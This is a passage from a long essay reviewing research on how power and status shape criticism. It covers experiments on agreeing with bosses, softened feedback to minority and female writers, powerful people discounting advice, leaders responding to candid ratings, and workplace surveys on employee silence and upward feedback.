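Some people might change their minds because they are uncertain or like to agree. To measure this, Robin and colleagues ran a version in which chance decided the pay and the boss had no task. Subordinates then moved towards the boss's view in 31.6 per cent of cases. This was 25 percentage points lower than when the boss controlled pay, and the difference is a reasonable estimate of how often that control changed what people said.

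Subordinates also moved further towards the boss's opinion when the boss controlled the pay. Among those who didn't move away from it, subordinates closed 42 per cent of the gap on average, compared with 19 per cent when pay was random. A subordinate who had rated the reggae at 20 and met a boss who had rated it at 70 would typically report about 41 if the boss controlled the pay and about 30 if pay was random. Subordinates were less likely to change an opinion they had said meant a lot to them.

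In a version where subordinates could not change their opinions, the one whose view was closest to the boss's was about 22 percentage points more likely to get the 10 points. When bosses knew that the opinions might be insincere, this advantage fell to about 10 percentage points. Having the best quiz score had a larger effect, raising the chance by 32 and 35 percentage points in the two versions. In Prendergast's yes-men model, a boss rewards agreement because it is a sign that the employee has done the work. But liking reggae is not a sign of general knowledge, so these bosses seem to have favoured people who resembled them, even though they gained nothing by it.

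Robin and colleagues also tried three remedies. Deducting one point from subordinates each time they changed an opinion made them do so less often. Linking the boss's pay to the group's quiz scores reduced the reward for agreement but did not remove it. Giving the boss a more accurate measure of ability, by asking all three subordinates the same four questions, made little difference.

Nobody in this experiment had a mistake to correct. People who adjust their stated opinion of a song for 28 cents might still tell a boss that the accounts are wrong, because more depends on it and they would feel worse about staying silent. But a real boss also controls far more than 28 cents, which could discourage them from speaking up.

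### Gentler criticism of people with low status

Several experiments have found that people give milder criticism to writers from groups that others look down on, which suggests that people don't soften criticism only for those above them. In *Feedback to minorities*, Harber (1998) led white American undergraduates to believe that they were commenting on an essay by a fellow student, who was either Black or white. The undergraduates were less critical of the essay's content when they thought the writer was Black, but not of mechanical matters such as grammar.

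Harber attributes this to white critics wanting to be, or at least appear, unprejudiced. Criticism of an argument is partly a matter of opinion, so the critic or the writer might suspect prejudice behind it. A misspelt word is wrong whoever wrote it, so the critic can safely point it out.

Other studies have repeated the finding, sometimes with exceptions. In *Students' race and teachers' social support affect the positive feedback bias*, Tsang, Gengaro, Harber and colleagues (2012) tested 113 white schoolteachers in two school districts, according to Live Science's *'Positive Bias' May Be Hurting Minority Students*. Teachers who felt unsupported by colleagues and school administrators were more lenient towards a Black student, but those who felt supported were not, according to Rutgers University's *Are Some Teachers Hurting Students With Too Much Praise?*. When teachers thought the student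 was Latino, they were lenient whether or not they felt supported. In *The conflicted language of interracial feedback*, Reeves, Pennebaker, Harber and colleagues (2019) found that white undergraduates gave a Black writer more praise for a poor essay and more encouragement to become a professional writer.

Researchers outside Harber's group have found something similar. Croft and Schmader (2012) compared feedback to Indigenous and white students in Canada. *Non-communicated judgements of, versus feedback on, students’ essays* (Nishen and Kessels, 2022) reports that both groups in that study received about the same amount of praise, but the Indigenous students received less criticism. The Indigenous students would have missed criticism that could have helped them improve.

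Nishen and Kessels had 132 trainee teachers in Germany comment on essays by supposed pupils with and without a Turkish family background. Half wrote comments for the pupils and half only for the researchers. Comments meant for pupils were more positive, in line with the general kindness that Benoît and colleagues found. The trainees also rated the essay by the pupil with a Turkish background more favourably, by a similar amount whether or not the pupil would see their comments. They therefore don't seem to have hidden a harsher opinion from that pupil in particular. They may have wanted the researchers to think them unprejudiced, or they may have judged the essay by a lower standard.

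The evidence about women is more mixed. Lily Jampol and Vivian Zayas ran two experiments, which Cornell University described in *Women are told more white lies in evaluations than men* (2020). In the first, participants read a manager's feedback to an underperforming employee and guessed the employee's sex. When the feedback was kind but untrue, they overwhelmingly guessed that the employee was a woman. This shows what people expect but doesn't measure how managers behave.

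In the second experiment, participants graded two weak essays without knowing who had written them, then learned that one writer was a man and the other a woman and gave each of them feedback. They raised the woman's grade by nearly a full letter and left the man's unchanged. Because they had already given the woman's essay a lower grade, this is strong evidence that they had noticed its faults and chose to hide them. However, the sample was small, with 66 people compared with 182 in the first experiment, according to Quartz's *New evidence suggests women get kinder, less honest feedback at work*.

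In a larger exercise, Benoît and colleagues showed evaluators each essay under a man's or a woman's name, and the evaluators gave men and women equally positive comments on essays with similar grades. Both results might hold if people inflate feedback to women mainly when the work is poor, since Jampol and Zayas used only weak essays and Benoît and colleagues used whatever their participants wrote.

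A study of music criticism offers some support for the first result. Leah Sheppard's team at Washington State University and Colorado State University analysed three years of album reviews in *Rolling Stone*. Women received about 10 per cent more positive comment than men whose albums had the same star rating, according to PsyPost's *New research sheds light on why women receive less critical performance feedback*. The difference is hard to interpret because critics also choose the ratings. If they gave women fewer stars than equally good albums by men, their comments on the women's albums would look generous for the rating even if they were fair.

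### What this means for power as an explanation

The student writers in these experiments had no control over their critics' pay, marks or careers, so power in the ordinary sense doesn't explain why the critics went easy on them. Power as Emerson defines it might, because a Black student can accuse a white one of prejudice, and the white student therefore depends on the Black student for something valuable, a good reputation.

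*The positive feedback bias as a response to out-group unfriendliness* (2004) reports an experiment that counts against this reply. White participants gave feedback to partners who were working with the researchers and who acted either friendly or unfriendly. Participants with an unfriendly Black partner gave an especially high proportion of positive comments. They also rated that partner the most positively afterwards, when they had little reason to worry about the impression they were making. More likely, they wanted to keep thinking of themselves as unprejudiced.

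These experiments don't show that power has no effect. Robin and colleagues found that students in Lyon changed their stated opinions when someone else controlled their pay, though the opinions were about music and politics. Huber and colleagues found a large effect of eminence, but power played no part in it. None of the experiments tested whether critics who have seen a real fault will mention it to someone with real power over them.

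Criticism also depends on whether the person being judged will read it. Nishen and Kessels point out that earlier studies often found people harsher on ethnic minority students when reporting to a third party, and gentler when addressing the students themselves. A low-status student can therefore get a worse mark and less explanation of what was wrong. Smith's name improved both the comments on his paper and the verdict sent to the editor.

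Leniency towards junior people also makes the effect of rank harder to measure. Suppose that reviewers point out 80 per cent of the faults in a report by a colleague of their own rank, 65 per cent in one by a trainee whom they don't want to discourage, and 60 per cent in one by the finance director. A researcher who compared only the director with the trainee would find a gap of five percentage points and might conclude that rank hardly matters, even though the gap between the director and the colleague is 20 points.

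## Experiments on people who hold power

Bosses can disregard corrections, and they can discourage others from speaking up by doing most of the talking in meetings or by sidelining people who object. Researchers can't tell from watching real executives whether power causes this behaviour, because organisations may promote people who were already sure of themselves. They have therefore given power, or the feeling of it, to people chosen at random.

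### Creating power in the laboratory

The easiest method is to ask people to remember having power. Some participants write a few sentences about a time when they controlled whether someone else got what they wanted, or were in a position to evaluate someone. Others write about a time when someone had that kind of power over them, or about something neutral, such as a trip to the supermarket. Researchers expect the memory to bring back the feeling of having or lacking power, and expect that feeling to carry over into an unrelated task.

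People who write about being in charge do report feeling powerful afterwards, but nobody in the laboratory depends on them. They may also guess how the researchers expect them to behave. Other researchers avoid the first problem by giving participants a role with real power, such as dividing money among other players, although that power is over strangers and doesn't last long.

### Taking advice

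See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, used the recall method with 254 adults. The participants estimated the value of the coins in three jars, wrote about their memories, then saw another person's estimates and could revise their own. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

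A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. People who had recalled having power gave the advice an average weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who had recalled lacking it and 0.26 for those who had listed their recent meals. The group that recalled having power was also more confident in its first estimates, which were no more accurate than the other groups'.

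The advice in that experiment was always correct, so ignoring it was always a mistake. In another experiment, See and colleagues asked 126 students to estimate tuition fees at seven American universities and gave them real advice of varying quality. When two people are about equally well informed, averaging their estimates is a good strategy because their errors partly cancel. If the true fee is $40,000, and you guess $30,000 while your adviser guesses $46,000, the average is $38,000, which is only $2,000 off.

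Students who had recalled having power again gave the advice less weight (0.19 against 0.25). Their final estimates were wrong by $10,015 on average, compared with $8,748 for the other group, but a difference that large would arise by chance about nine times in a hundred. There is stronger evidence that they made poorer use of the advice. If everyone had averaged their first estimate with the advice, the error would have been $8,473 for the high-power group and $8,250 for the low-power group. The high-power group therefore did $1,542 worse than averaging, and the low-power group $498 worse.

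A survey of people with jobs found a much weaker effect. Before starting a business degree, 208 people rated their own power at work, and their colleagues rated how open they were to input. The correlation between the two ratings was −0.09, too weak to distinguish from chance. The relationship became clearer once the researchers allowed for sex, how long the colleagues had worked with the person and whether they thought the person was a good leader. Even then, someone at the top of the six-point power scale would score only about a quarter of a point lower on openness than someone at the bottom. The raters were peers and team members, so the survey doesn't show how these people treated advice from their subordinates.

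*Power, competitiveness, and advice taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) found much larger effects with the recall method. In the first experiment, 107 students guessed people's weights from photographs and earned a dollar for each guess within 10 pounds. Students who had recalled having power completely ignored the advice on 66 per cent of their guesses, compared with 34 per cent for students who had recalled a neutral memory and 26 per cent for those who had recalled lacking power.

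The researchers then asked whether powerful people would at least listen to experts. They told each of 199 students that their adviser had been either average or among the top 5 per cent in an earlier session. In a later experiment, all 202 participants recalled having power. Half expected to compete with the adviser in another task, and half expected to cooperate. The table shows how often participants ignored the advice.

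| Participants | Average adviser | Expert adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled lacking power | 31% | 7% |
| Recalled having power | 53% | 56% |
| Recalled having power, expected to compete with adviser | 37% | 39% |
| Recalled having power, expected to cooperate with adviser | 36% | 15% |

People who had recalled lacking power listened to experts much more than to average advisers, but people who had recalled having power did not. Tost and colleagues think that an expert threatens a powerful person's standing and so makes them competitive. Powerful students with an expert adviser reported feeling more competitive than powerless students with one (5.7 against 4.3 on a seven-point scale). Powerful people resisted experts much less when they expected to cooperate, which suggests that a finance director might take a correction better from a colleague on the same project than from a rival department.

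All of these experiments involved only mild criticism. An adviser's estimate implied that the participant's own might be wrong, but nobody said so. The adviser was also a stranger of no particular rank. The experiments show that feeling powerful can make people less open to other opinions in general, but they don't show how a boss reacts when a subordinate points out a mistake.

### How far to trust the recall method

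Both teams used the recall method with jars of coins, so each experiment is a rough check on the other. People who felt powerful gave advice a similar weight in both, 0.19 for See and colleagues and 0.14 for Tost and colleagues. The weights for people who felt powerless differed much more, at 0.28 and 0.63 respectively. The gap between the two groups was therefore more than five times as large for Tost and colleagues (0.49) as for See and colleagues (0.09).

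Some of this could be due to the participants, who were adults online in the first case and students in a laboratory in the second. Tost and colleagues also paid participants for accuracy, but in See and colleagues' experiment on tuition fees, a chance to win a prize for accuracy made no difference.

The teams also found different causes for the gap. In See and colleagues' experiment, recalling a lack of power had no clear effect compared with a neutral memory, so the gap came mainly from people who felt powerful. In the first experiment by Tost and colleagues, recalling power and recalling a lack of it both had an effect. A study that compares only powerful and powerless people may therefore exaggerate the effect of power, because some of the difference may come from powerless people being unusually ready to listen.

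The larger estimate also warrants caution because Harvard University revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025, after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. This doesn't show that the experiments on advice are flawed. Many Co-Authors, a project to record where the data in Gino's joint papers came from, invited all 143 of her co-authors to contribute and publishes their answers without vetting them. Until researchers unconnected with the original work repeat these experiments, See and colleagues' smaller figure is the safer estimate.

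### Leaders who do the talking

A leader who talks most of the time leaves less room for anyone else to raise a problem. *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2013) studied this with 106 students in 20 teams, using a computer simulation of climbing Mount Everest. Each team had an appointed leader, and its members had different information about things like the weather, supplies and health, so the team did badly if they didn't share it.

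The day before the team task, half of the leaders wrote about a time when they had power. Their teammates later estimated that these leaders had talked for 33 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for the other leaders. An equal share in a team of five would be 20 per cent. Teammates also rated the leaders who had written about power as less open to ideas (4.8 against 5.4 out of 7), and their teams achieved 59 per cent of their goals, compared with 76 per cent for the other teams.

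However, the high-power leaders had also written about how their experience of power could guide their approach to the team, while the other leaders had no writing task. The high-power leaders may have taken the task as a hint to be more forceful. The experiment therefore can't show that feeling powerful was enough to make leaders dominate.

A second experiment asked 48 teams of three to solve a murder mystery in which each member had some clues that the others lacked. The researchers varied whether one member had recalled having power and whether that person wore a name tag saying "LEADER". The Association for Psychological Science's *Beware the Long-Winded Leader* reports that people who had recalled having power behaved more autocratically with or without the title, but made the team less open only when they had the title.Silencing the team therefore required both a domineering leader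 and teammates who thought the leader was entitled to dominate.

In a third experiment, the researchers told leaders that everyone on the team had something unique to contribute. Those leaders were more open to input, and their teams did better. This suggests that people who feel powerful can still listen when reminded that it is useful.

### Approval and candour

Oc, Bashshur and Moore (2015), in *Speaking truth to power*, gave participants real control and then varied what their subordinates told them. The Association for Psychological Science's *One Way to Rein in Powerful People?* describes an experiment with 86 people, who each believed they were playing with three anonymous others. Each participant received 100 points and could keep as many as they liked, with the rest split equally among the other three. Points were worth money at the end, so every point a participant kept reduced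 what the others earned. An equal division would have given each player 25 points.

After each round, leaders received a rating, supposedly from the other players, of how fair they had been on a five-point scale. The other players did not exist, and a computer produced the ratings. Some leaders received compliant feedback, which was favourable however much they kept. Others received candid feedback, which was favourable when they shared equally and unfavourable when they took more than the rest.

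Leaders who always heard approval kept a growing share of the points as the game went on. Leaders who received candid feedback took significantly less overall, and even less in the round after an unfavourable rating. A second experiment suggested that guilt partly explained this. Leaders felt guiltier after an unfavourable rating and then took less, and felt less guilty after a favourable one and then took more.

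This experiment shows a harm from missing criticism that the experiments on advice cannot show. Leaders who heard only approval behaved worse, in addition to remaining unaware of a mistake. They took more after favourable ratings, which suggests that approval itself had some effect, but it is less clear whether it encouraged them to take more or merely failed to stop them. A comparison with leaders who received no ratings would help to separate these explanations.

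The leaders also took notice of criticism from people who had no power over them, which seems to conflict with the findings on advice. One possible explanation is that the criticism was hard to doubt. Someone who has kept 70 points out of 100 knows that the others got 10 each, whereas someone who has misjudged a jar of coins can go on believing their own estimate. If so, powerful people will be more receptive to criticism of an obvious fault than to a difference of judgement. The game also let the leaders correct their behaviour privately and with little loss, whereas a chief executive who accepts that a strategy has failed may have to admit it to the board.

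Powerful people don't believe everything pleasant they hear, either. In *Poisoned Praise*, Kunstman, Fitzpatrick and Smith (2018) told students they would work with a partner as a boss, a subordinate or an equal. Bosses believed they would evaluate the partner and control the raffle money and bonus course credits. Each student wrote about how their personality resembled a cheetah, an elephant or a monkey, and received warm praise from the fictitious partner. The students then rated how much the praise was due to their own qualities, such as creativity, and how much to other causes, such as the partner's wish to be liked.

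Among the 121 students in the analysis, bosses discounted the praise more than subordinates or equals did, but on balance they still thought they deserved it. On seven-point scales, bosses rated their own qualities as a cause of the praise at an average of 4.8 and other causes at 4.5, while subordinates' averages were 5.2 and 4.1.

In a second experiment with 140 students, bosses also discounted neutral feedback more than subordinates did, which suggests that they take all feedback less seriously, not just flattery. The bosses thought worse of the partner only when the partner had praised them. Kunstman and colleagues did not test criticism, but they suggest that powerful people might dismiss it too, by putting it down to the critic's jealousy or incompetence.

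Scepticism about praise is also a poor substitute for criticism. A manager who knows that staff exaggerate can discount their compliments, but if staff praise good and bad plans in the same words, the manager still can't tell from the praise which plans are bad.

Criticism from subordinates can be more useful than criticism from supervisors. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Criticism and creativity* (2020) summarises two studies by Yeun Joon Kim and Junha Kim. One covered 225 people in creative jobs at a Korean health food company. The other was an experiment in which 365 students played supervisors, subordinates or peers, and researchers assessed their creativity after negative feedback. Supervisors criticised by subordinates concentrated on the task and became more creative, while people criticised by supervisors or peers tended to feel threatened and become less creative.

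A supervisor may find a subordinate's criticism easier to use because the subordinate can't sack them. Staff may also be franker with bosses who already take criticism well, which could explain some of the pattern in the company. The experiment avoids that problem, but a student playing a supervisor for a short time has little authority to defend.

### What happens to the critic

A boss can use a criticism well and still hold it against the person who made it. NC State's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line* reports on two studies published in 2025 that measured how much leaders empowered employees who spoke up. The studies compared "challenging voice", such as objecting to decisions or pointing out problems, with "supportive voice", such as praising the workplace and encouraging its leaders.

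In the first study, 143 professionals taking business degrees in China and 266 of their employees completed three surveys over six weeks. In the second, 528 adults in the United States imagined being a corporate leader and read one of six descriptions of an employee. In both, leaders were less willing to empower employees who challenged them and more willing to empower those who supported them. They saw challengers as threats to their leadership and supporters as people who shared their goals.

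The one exception was that leaders did not feel threatened by challenging employees who also helped them a great deal, for example when the leader had a heavy workload. Like people who expect to cooperate with an expert adviser, these leaders seem to take disagreement better from someone who is clearly on their side. An employee may therefore have to do extra work for the boss before it is safe to point out a mistake, and a new employee has had little chance to do that work.

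Some challengers in the survey in China may have been difficult or mistaken. The experiment deals with this problem better because the researchers decided what each participant read, but it measured what people said they would do as an imaginary leader. If real leaders behave the same way, employees have good reason to keep quiet. Emerson's theory of dependence predicts that they will keep quiet even if their boss never threatens anyone, because they can see who gets responsibility.

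Feeling threatened may matter more than power itself. Fast, Burris and Bartel (2014), in *Managing to Stay in the Dark*, studied managers who doubted they could meet the expectations of a manager's role. In a field study, these managers asked for less input than other managers, and their employees spoke up less. In an experiment, participants who were made to feel less capable as managers sought less input, were harsher in judging an employee who spoke up, and were less willing to act on the employee's suggestion. Defensiveness about their own competence explained the effect.

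This need not contradict See and colleagues' finding that powerful people ignore advice because they are too confident, since someone can be too sure of a particular answer while doubting that they deserve their job. Tackling inflated confidence, as See and colleagues suggest, might help a manager who is too sure of a forecast, but it could make a manager who is secretly afraid of looking incompetent more defensive.

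Rewarding flattery can also damage a leader's reputation. Across 13 studies with 4,612 participants in total, *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) found that observers often think a leader who does favours for a flatterer has naively fallen for the flattery. Observers then rate the leader as less competent, feel less committed to the leader and see the whole organisation as less fair. The effect on the leader's perceived warmth is mixed, because a favour can look generous, especially when the observer doesn't know the leader well.

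In principle, this should discourage leaders from rewarding flatterers, but only if the leaders know what observers think. Employees tend to keep criticism such as "you fell for flattery" from their boss. Flatterers also continue to benefit. Rogers and colleagues cite earlier research in which flatterers received better performance ratings and were more likely to win board appointments.

### How much of the loss lies with the receiver

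People without power also make poor use of advice. If the right response to an equally well-informed adviser is to average the two opinions, giving the advice a weight of 0.5, then the powerful participants in See and colleagues' coin experiment gave it 0.31 too little weight and the powerless ones 0.22 too little. By that standard, power accounted for about three tenths of the powerful group's shortfall, and for about a fifth in the experiment on tuition fees. These fractions depend on the comparison group and on a task with little at stake, but they suggest that powerful people are only somewhat worse at listening than everyone else.

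Leaders probably do more damage by discouraging criticism than by ignoring the criticism they hear. The leaders studied by Oc and colleagues changed their behaviour when they heard plain criticism, and supervisors in Kim and Kim's studies became more creative after receiving it. There is also evidence that leaders talk over their teams and withhold responsibility from people who challenge them, which could affect whether anyone speaks up at all. Counting only the criticisms that a boss hears and rejects would miss this effect. A boss who has frightened everyone into silence might even appear to take criticism well, because there is hardly any to reject.

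When employees keep quiet, it is hard to tell how much of the blame lies with them and how much with their boss. They may be responding sensibly to how the boss treated the last person who spoke up, or they may be wrong about a boss who would have welcomed the correction. An experiment could separate these cases by giving one participant real control over the others' pay, planting an error in that person's work, and deciding at random whether a subordinate points it out. The researchers could then record whether the boss corrects the error and how much the boss pays the subordinate who found it.

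## Surveys and ratings in workplaces

In real workplaces, researchers mostly ask employees what they have kept to themselves or collect the ratings employees give their managers, because it is usually not possible to plant a mistake for subordinates to find.

### Bad news on its way up

Three early studies examined whether subordinates distort the information they pass to their superiors: Read (1962), on industrial hierarchies, Athanassiades (1973), and Roberts and O'Reilly (1974). *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) summarises all three as finding that subordinates play down negative information. Employees seem to do this most when they hope for promotion and when they don't trust their supervisor, although the evidence is inconsistent.

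Emerson's theory of dependence would predict the link with ambition, because someone who wants a promotion depends more on the person who grants it. However, much of the bad news that ambitious people hide is about themselves. An engineer who reports a late project as being on schedule will cause the boss to make worse decisions, but hasn't withheld any criticism of the boss. These studies are therefore better evidence that bosses are badly informed than that they escape criticism.

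### What employees keep to themselves

Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees who were taking business degrees part-time. They worked in fields such as consulting, finance and advertising, and had been in their current jobs for four years on average. Thirty-four of them (85 per cent) said they had at least once felt unable to raise an issue with their bosses even though they thought it was important.

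About half (51 per cent) said they were generally comfortable raising concerns with those above them, so at least a third of the sample had kept quiet about something despite feeling this way. A further 23 per cent were not comfortable at all, and the rest could speak only to certain people or about certain issues. The 85 per cent figure is a poor measure of how often people keep quiet, because someone who raised fifty concerns and withheld one counts the same as someone who never speaks.

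The most common subject of silence was the competence or performance of a colleague or supervisor, which 37.5 per cent mentioned. Next came problems with how the organisation worked (35 per cent), pay (27.5 per cent) and disagreement with company policies or decisions (22.5 per cent). One in five had kept quiet about an ethical matter or unfair treatment. People gave these reasons, often more than one each:

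| Reason for keeping quiet | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Own inexperience or junior position | 32.5% |
| Fear of a bad label, such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| Hierarchical or unsupportive organisation | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Worry about upsetting or harming someone else | 20% |
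| Unsupportive or distant supervisor | 20% |

More people feared a bad label than feared punishment. Milliken and colleagues suggest that once coworkers think of Joe as a troublemaker, they take even his innocent questions as attempts to cause trouble. They trust him less and leave him out of discussions, so he finds it harder to get help and does his job less well. A boss who sincerely promises not to punish criticism can't prevent this, because much of the harm comes from Joe's peers.

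If a boss disregards criticism, employees can come to believe that speaking up would change nothing and eventually stop offering criticism.

Nobody in the table kept quiet because they assumed the boss was right, but the interviews could hardly have detected status inference. Interviewers asked about concerns that people felt unable to raise, and an employee who has decided that the finance director's strange figure must be correct no longer has a concern to report.

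Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 suggested that other employees knew about the problem and felt equally unable to mention it. Criticism was therefore circulating among colleagues without reaching the person who could act on it. Some had learned to be careful from their own experience, and others from watching what happened to colleagues. A woman at a financial services firm knew that when someone else raised the same concern, the boss replied, "you got what you deserved". In 2000, Morrison and Milliken proposed that employees form shared beliefs in this way about the dangers of speaking up, and that silence can then spread from one subject to many. If so, a team can stay silent under a new manager because of beliefs it formed under the previous one.

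Milliken and colleagues note that their sample was small and fairly young, and that participants relied on memory. They think business students prefer to see themselves as outspoken, which would mean the true level of silence was higher than reported. But people with a story about keeping quiet may have been more willing to volunteer. A more basic problem is that the interviewers didn't ask how often these employees withheld criticism from peers or subordinates. People are also reluctant to give bad news to friends and strangers, so the interviews show that silence towards bosses is common, but not that it is more common than silence towards anyone else.

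Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan examined whether feeling powerless makes people keep quiet. According to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*, they ran a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees in many industries. People who felt they had little power relative to others at work were more likely to withhold concerns. IEDP's *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?* reports that this effect was much smaller when they saw their supervisor as open to input.

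That finding doesn't imply that people hear steadily less criticism as they rise. A chief executive's direct reports are powerful, and many have savings and could find another job. They may feel freer to object than a warehouse worker who reports to a shift supervisor. But they also have larger salaries to lose, so it isn't obvious which boss will hear more criticism.

### Signed and unsigned ratings

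In 360-degree feedback, a manager's superiors, peers and subordinates rate the manager, usually on a questionnaire about specific behaviour. *Coming Full Circle* (Morgeson, Mumford and Campion, 2005) cites a report that 90 per cent of the thousand largest American companies used some form of it. Subordinates can tell a company things that superiors can't. *Management Performance from Different Perspectives* (Adsit, Crom and colleagues, 1994) studied 3,232 managers at an information systems firm and found that supervisors' and subordinates' ratings were related, but not closely.

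Antonioni (1994) compared how subordinates rated their own managers when the ratings were anonymous and when the managers would know who gave them. According to Morgeson and colleagues, subordinates gave higher ratings when they were identified because they worried about the repercussions of giving low ones. Managers liked the process better when raters were identified, while subordinates preferred anonymity. The theory of dependence predicts this difference between anonymous and identified ratings.

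If people rate their bosses higher when they sign the ratings, that doesn't show that rank is the reason, because people also inflate ratings of those below them. In an experiment described in *Effects of Feedback Accountability and Self-Rating Information on Employee Appraisals* (2007), students played supervisors and rated a fictitious subordinate's clerical work. When the work was fairly poor, they rated it more generously if they expected to give the subordinate feedback. To isolate the effect of rank, a company could compare how much signing raises ratings of superiors, peers and subordinates. If signing added 0.5 points to ratings of bosses and 0.3 points to ratings of subordinates, the boss's power could explain only the 0.2-point difference.

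Another experiment tried to separate fear from politeness. In *Effects of anonymity and retaliatory potential on student evaluations of faculty performance*, 188 students at an American university rated a professor. Those who signed their ratings were more positive, but the professor's potential to retaliate made no clear difference. This suggests that students were being polite rather than afraid. However, they may not have taken the threat of retaliation seriously, or signing may have worried them regardless of what the researchers said about retaliation.

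Anonymous ratings may be harsher without being more accurate. In *Accountability and accuracy in subordinates' ratings of their supervisors' performance*, Doyle and Goffin (2018) compared anonymous raters with raters whom the supervisor could identify and raters who had to answer to a consultant. The two accountable groups were generally more accurate, although not every difference was statistically significant. Doyle's thesis, *Subordinate Ratings of Supervisor Performance*, describes an experiment on the same question in which 150 people rated videos of four trainers. People rating a stranger on video have little to fear, so such an experiment can show that anonymity makes raters careless but not how much it protects frightened employees. A company might get more accurate ratings and still give employees some protection by making raters answer to an outsider who keeps their names from the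 boss.

Managers may also find anonymous criticism easier to disregard. *The Effect of Anonymity in Upward Performance Evaluations* reports that when employees volunteered negative feedback, managers changed their behaviour less if it was anonymous. Making feedback compulsory reduced the difference, perhaps because managers could no longer dismiss it as coming from a few disgruntled employees. In an invented example, anonymity raises the share of subordinates who report a fault from 40 to 60 per cent but lowers the chance that the manager acts on a report from 75 to 50 per cent. Either way, 30 per cent of subordinates make a report that the manager acts on (0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6 × 0.5).

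The precautions that protect raters can also remove the useful part of a criticism. Morgeson and colleagues report that companies should have ratings from at least three people before giving a manager any results, and that some advisers recommend removing names and events from written comments. "You ignored the currency error in the March forecast" might then become "could be more open to corrections". The scores are no more specific than the edited comments, because raters who think well of a manager tend to give high marks for everything, and most researchers combine all the qualities into one overall leadership score. Managers who choose their own raters may pick people who like them.

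Some managers improve after receiving these ratings. Morgeson and colleagues describe a study by Walker and Smither (1999) that followed managers through five annual rounds. Managers' scores rose over time, and they rose more in years when managers met their subordinates to discuss the previous results. However, Smither and colleagues found in 1995 that managers who received feedback were no more likely to improve than managers who didn't. The meetings may therefore matter more than the scores, or managers who were already trying to improve may be more likely to hold meetings.

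### Whether senior people misjudge themselves more

Companies often compare these ratings with managers' ratings of themselves. *It's lonely at the top* is usually cited for the claim that the gap widens with rank, but it compared average gaps. If one manager rates herself a point higher than her colleagues do and another rates himself a point lower than his colleagues do, their average gap is zero, even though both disagree with their colleagues.

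On self-control, for example, lower-ranking employees rated themselves an average of 0.29 points below their colleagues' ratings, while managers rated themselves 0.02 points above. This is one of the 19 competencies on which managers had the "larger" gap, because 0.02 is greater than −0.29, even though the managers' average was much closer to their colleagues' view.

The typical size of an individual's gap, whether too high or too low, can be calculated from the average gap and the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's gaps vary:

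typical gap = √(average gap² + standard deviation²)

For self-control, the typical gap is 0.99 points for managers (√(0.02² + 0.99²)) and 1.06 for lower-ranking employees (√(0.29² + 1.02²)). Managers have the smaller typical gap on 14 of the 20 competencies. This doesn't show that managers know themselves better, because the differences are mostly small and lower-ranking employees may have had fewer raters, which would make their colleagues' averages less reliable. The figures suggest that managers' errors lean further upwards but aren't larger overall.

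A general shortage of feedback should lead some people to overrate themselves and others to underrate themselves. A tendency to overrate could come from vanity, or from hearing plenty of praise and little criticism. Organisations may also promote people who already thought highly of themselves, in which case the tendency would exist before anyone had a reason to fear them.

Selection could also hide a real loss of feedback. Church's *Managerial Self-Awareness in High-Performing Individuals in Organizations* (1997) found no link between managers' rank and the gap between their self-ratings and their subordinates' ratings of them. It also compared 134 high-performing managers with 470 average ones and found a smaller gap among the high performers. If companies promote their best performers, senior managers should be more self-aware than junior ones. The lack of a difference might therefore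 mean that senior managers lost some self-awareness after they were promoted. Researchers would have to follow the same people through a promotion to find out.

Johnson and Ferstl (1999, summarised by Morgeson and colleagues) found that managers who had rated themselves higher than their subordinates rated them tended to improve afterwards. Managers performing moderately or very well who had rated themselves lower tended to decline. If learning their subordinates' opinion was enough to change the first group's behaviour, at least some of them had probably lacked information rather than refused to listen. Part of the change may be chance, though, because a manager whose subordinates happened to give unusually low ratings one year will look overconfident that year and improved the next.

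### Leaders who think they are approachable

The business school professor Megan Reitz and the researcher John Higgins have studied what leaders believe about their own openness. In IEDP's *Speaking Up at Work* (2018), Reitz describes interviews with more than 150 senior managers in fields including banking, manufacturing, health and the military. Leaders commonly thought that the people reporting to them should be comfortable telling them harsh truths. Many of those people disagreed and expected their boss to ignore them or mark them out as troublemakers. By 2019 the project had involved more than 4,000 people, according to HR Magazine's *The difficulties of speaking truth to power*, and Reitz and Higgins concluded that leaders don't realise how intimidating they are. They argue that even saying "my door is always open" can put staff off speaking up, because it reminds them that the door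 belongs to the leader.

They also describe a human resources director who had spent ten years on the board of a manufacturing company. She was the only woman on the board, and despite her seat she lacked the status to criticise her colleagues. They were likely to shout her down or ignore her, so she rarely told them what they needed to hear.

Leaders overrate themselves as listeners, but so do other people. In an account of Reitz's work, EF Corporate Learning (2026) reports that almost everyone rates their own listening highly. Reitz explains, "We rate ourselves on our intent", whereas we judge other people by what they do. A senior manager or a trainee may sincerely believe they are listening when they only mean to. The manager's mistake probably does more harm, because more people have information that the manager needs.

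Some of the disagreement may also come from employees misjudging their leaders, since Abi-Esber and colleagues found that people underestimate how much others want to hear about their faults. The project also recruited people through an open online survey and offered them the results, which may have attracted those who already thought speaking up was a problem. A better test would record what a leader does when someone brings a real criticism, then compare it with what the leader and the staff had each predicted.

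### Counting criticism at each rank

None of these studies counted the criticisms that people at different ranks received. The interviews recorded what some employees had withheld from their superiors, and the questionnaires recorded scores that people gave when asked. Neither method shows whether a director hears less unprompted criticism than a clerk.

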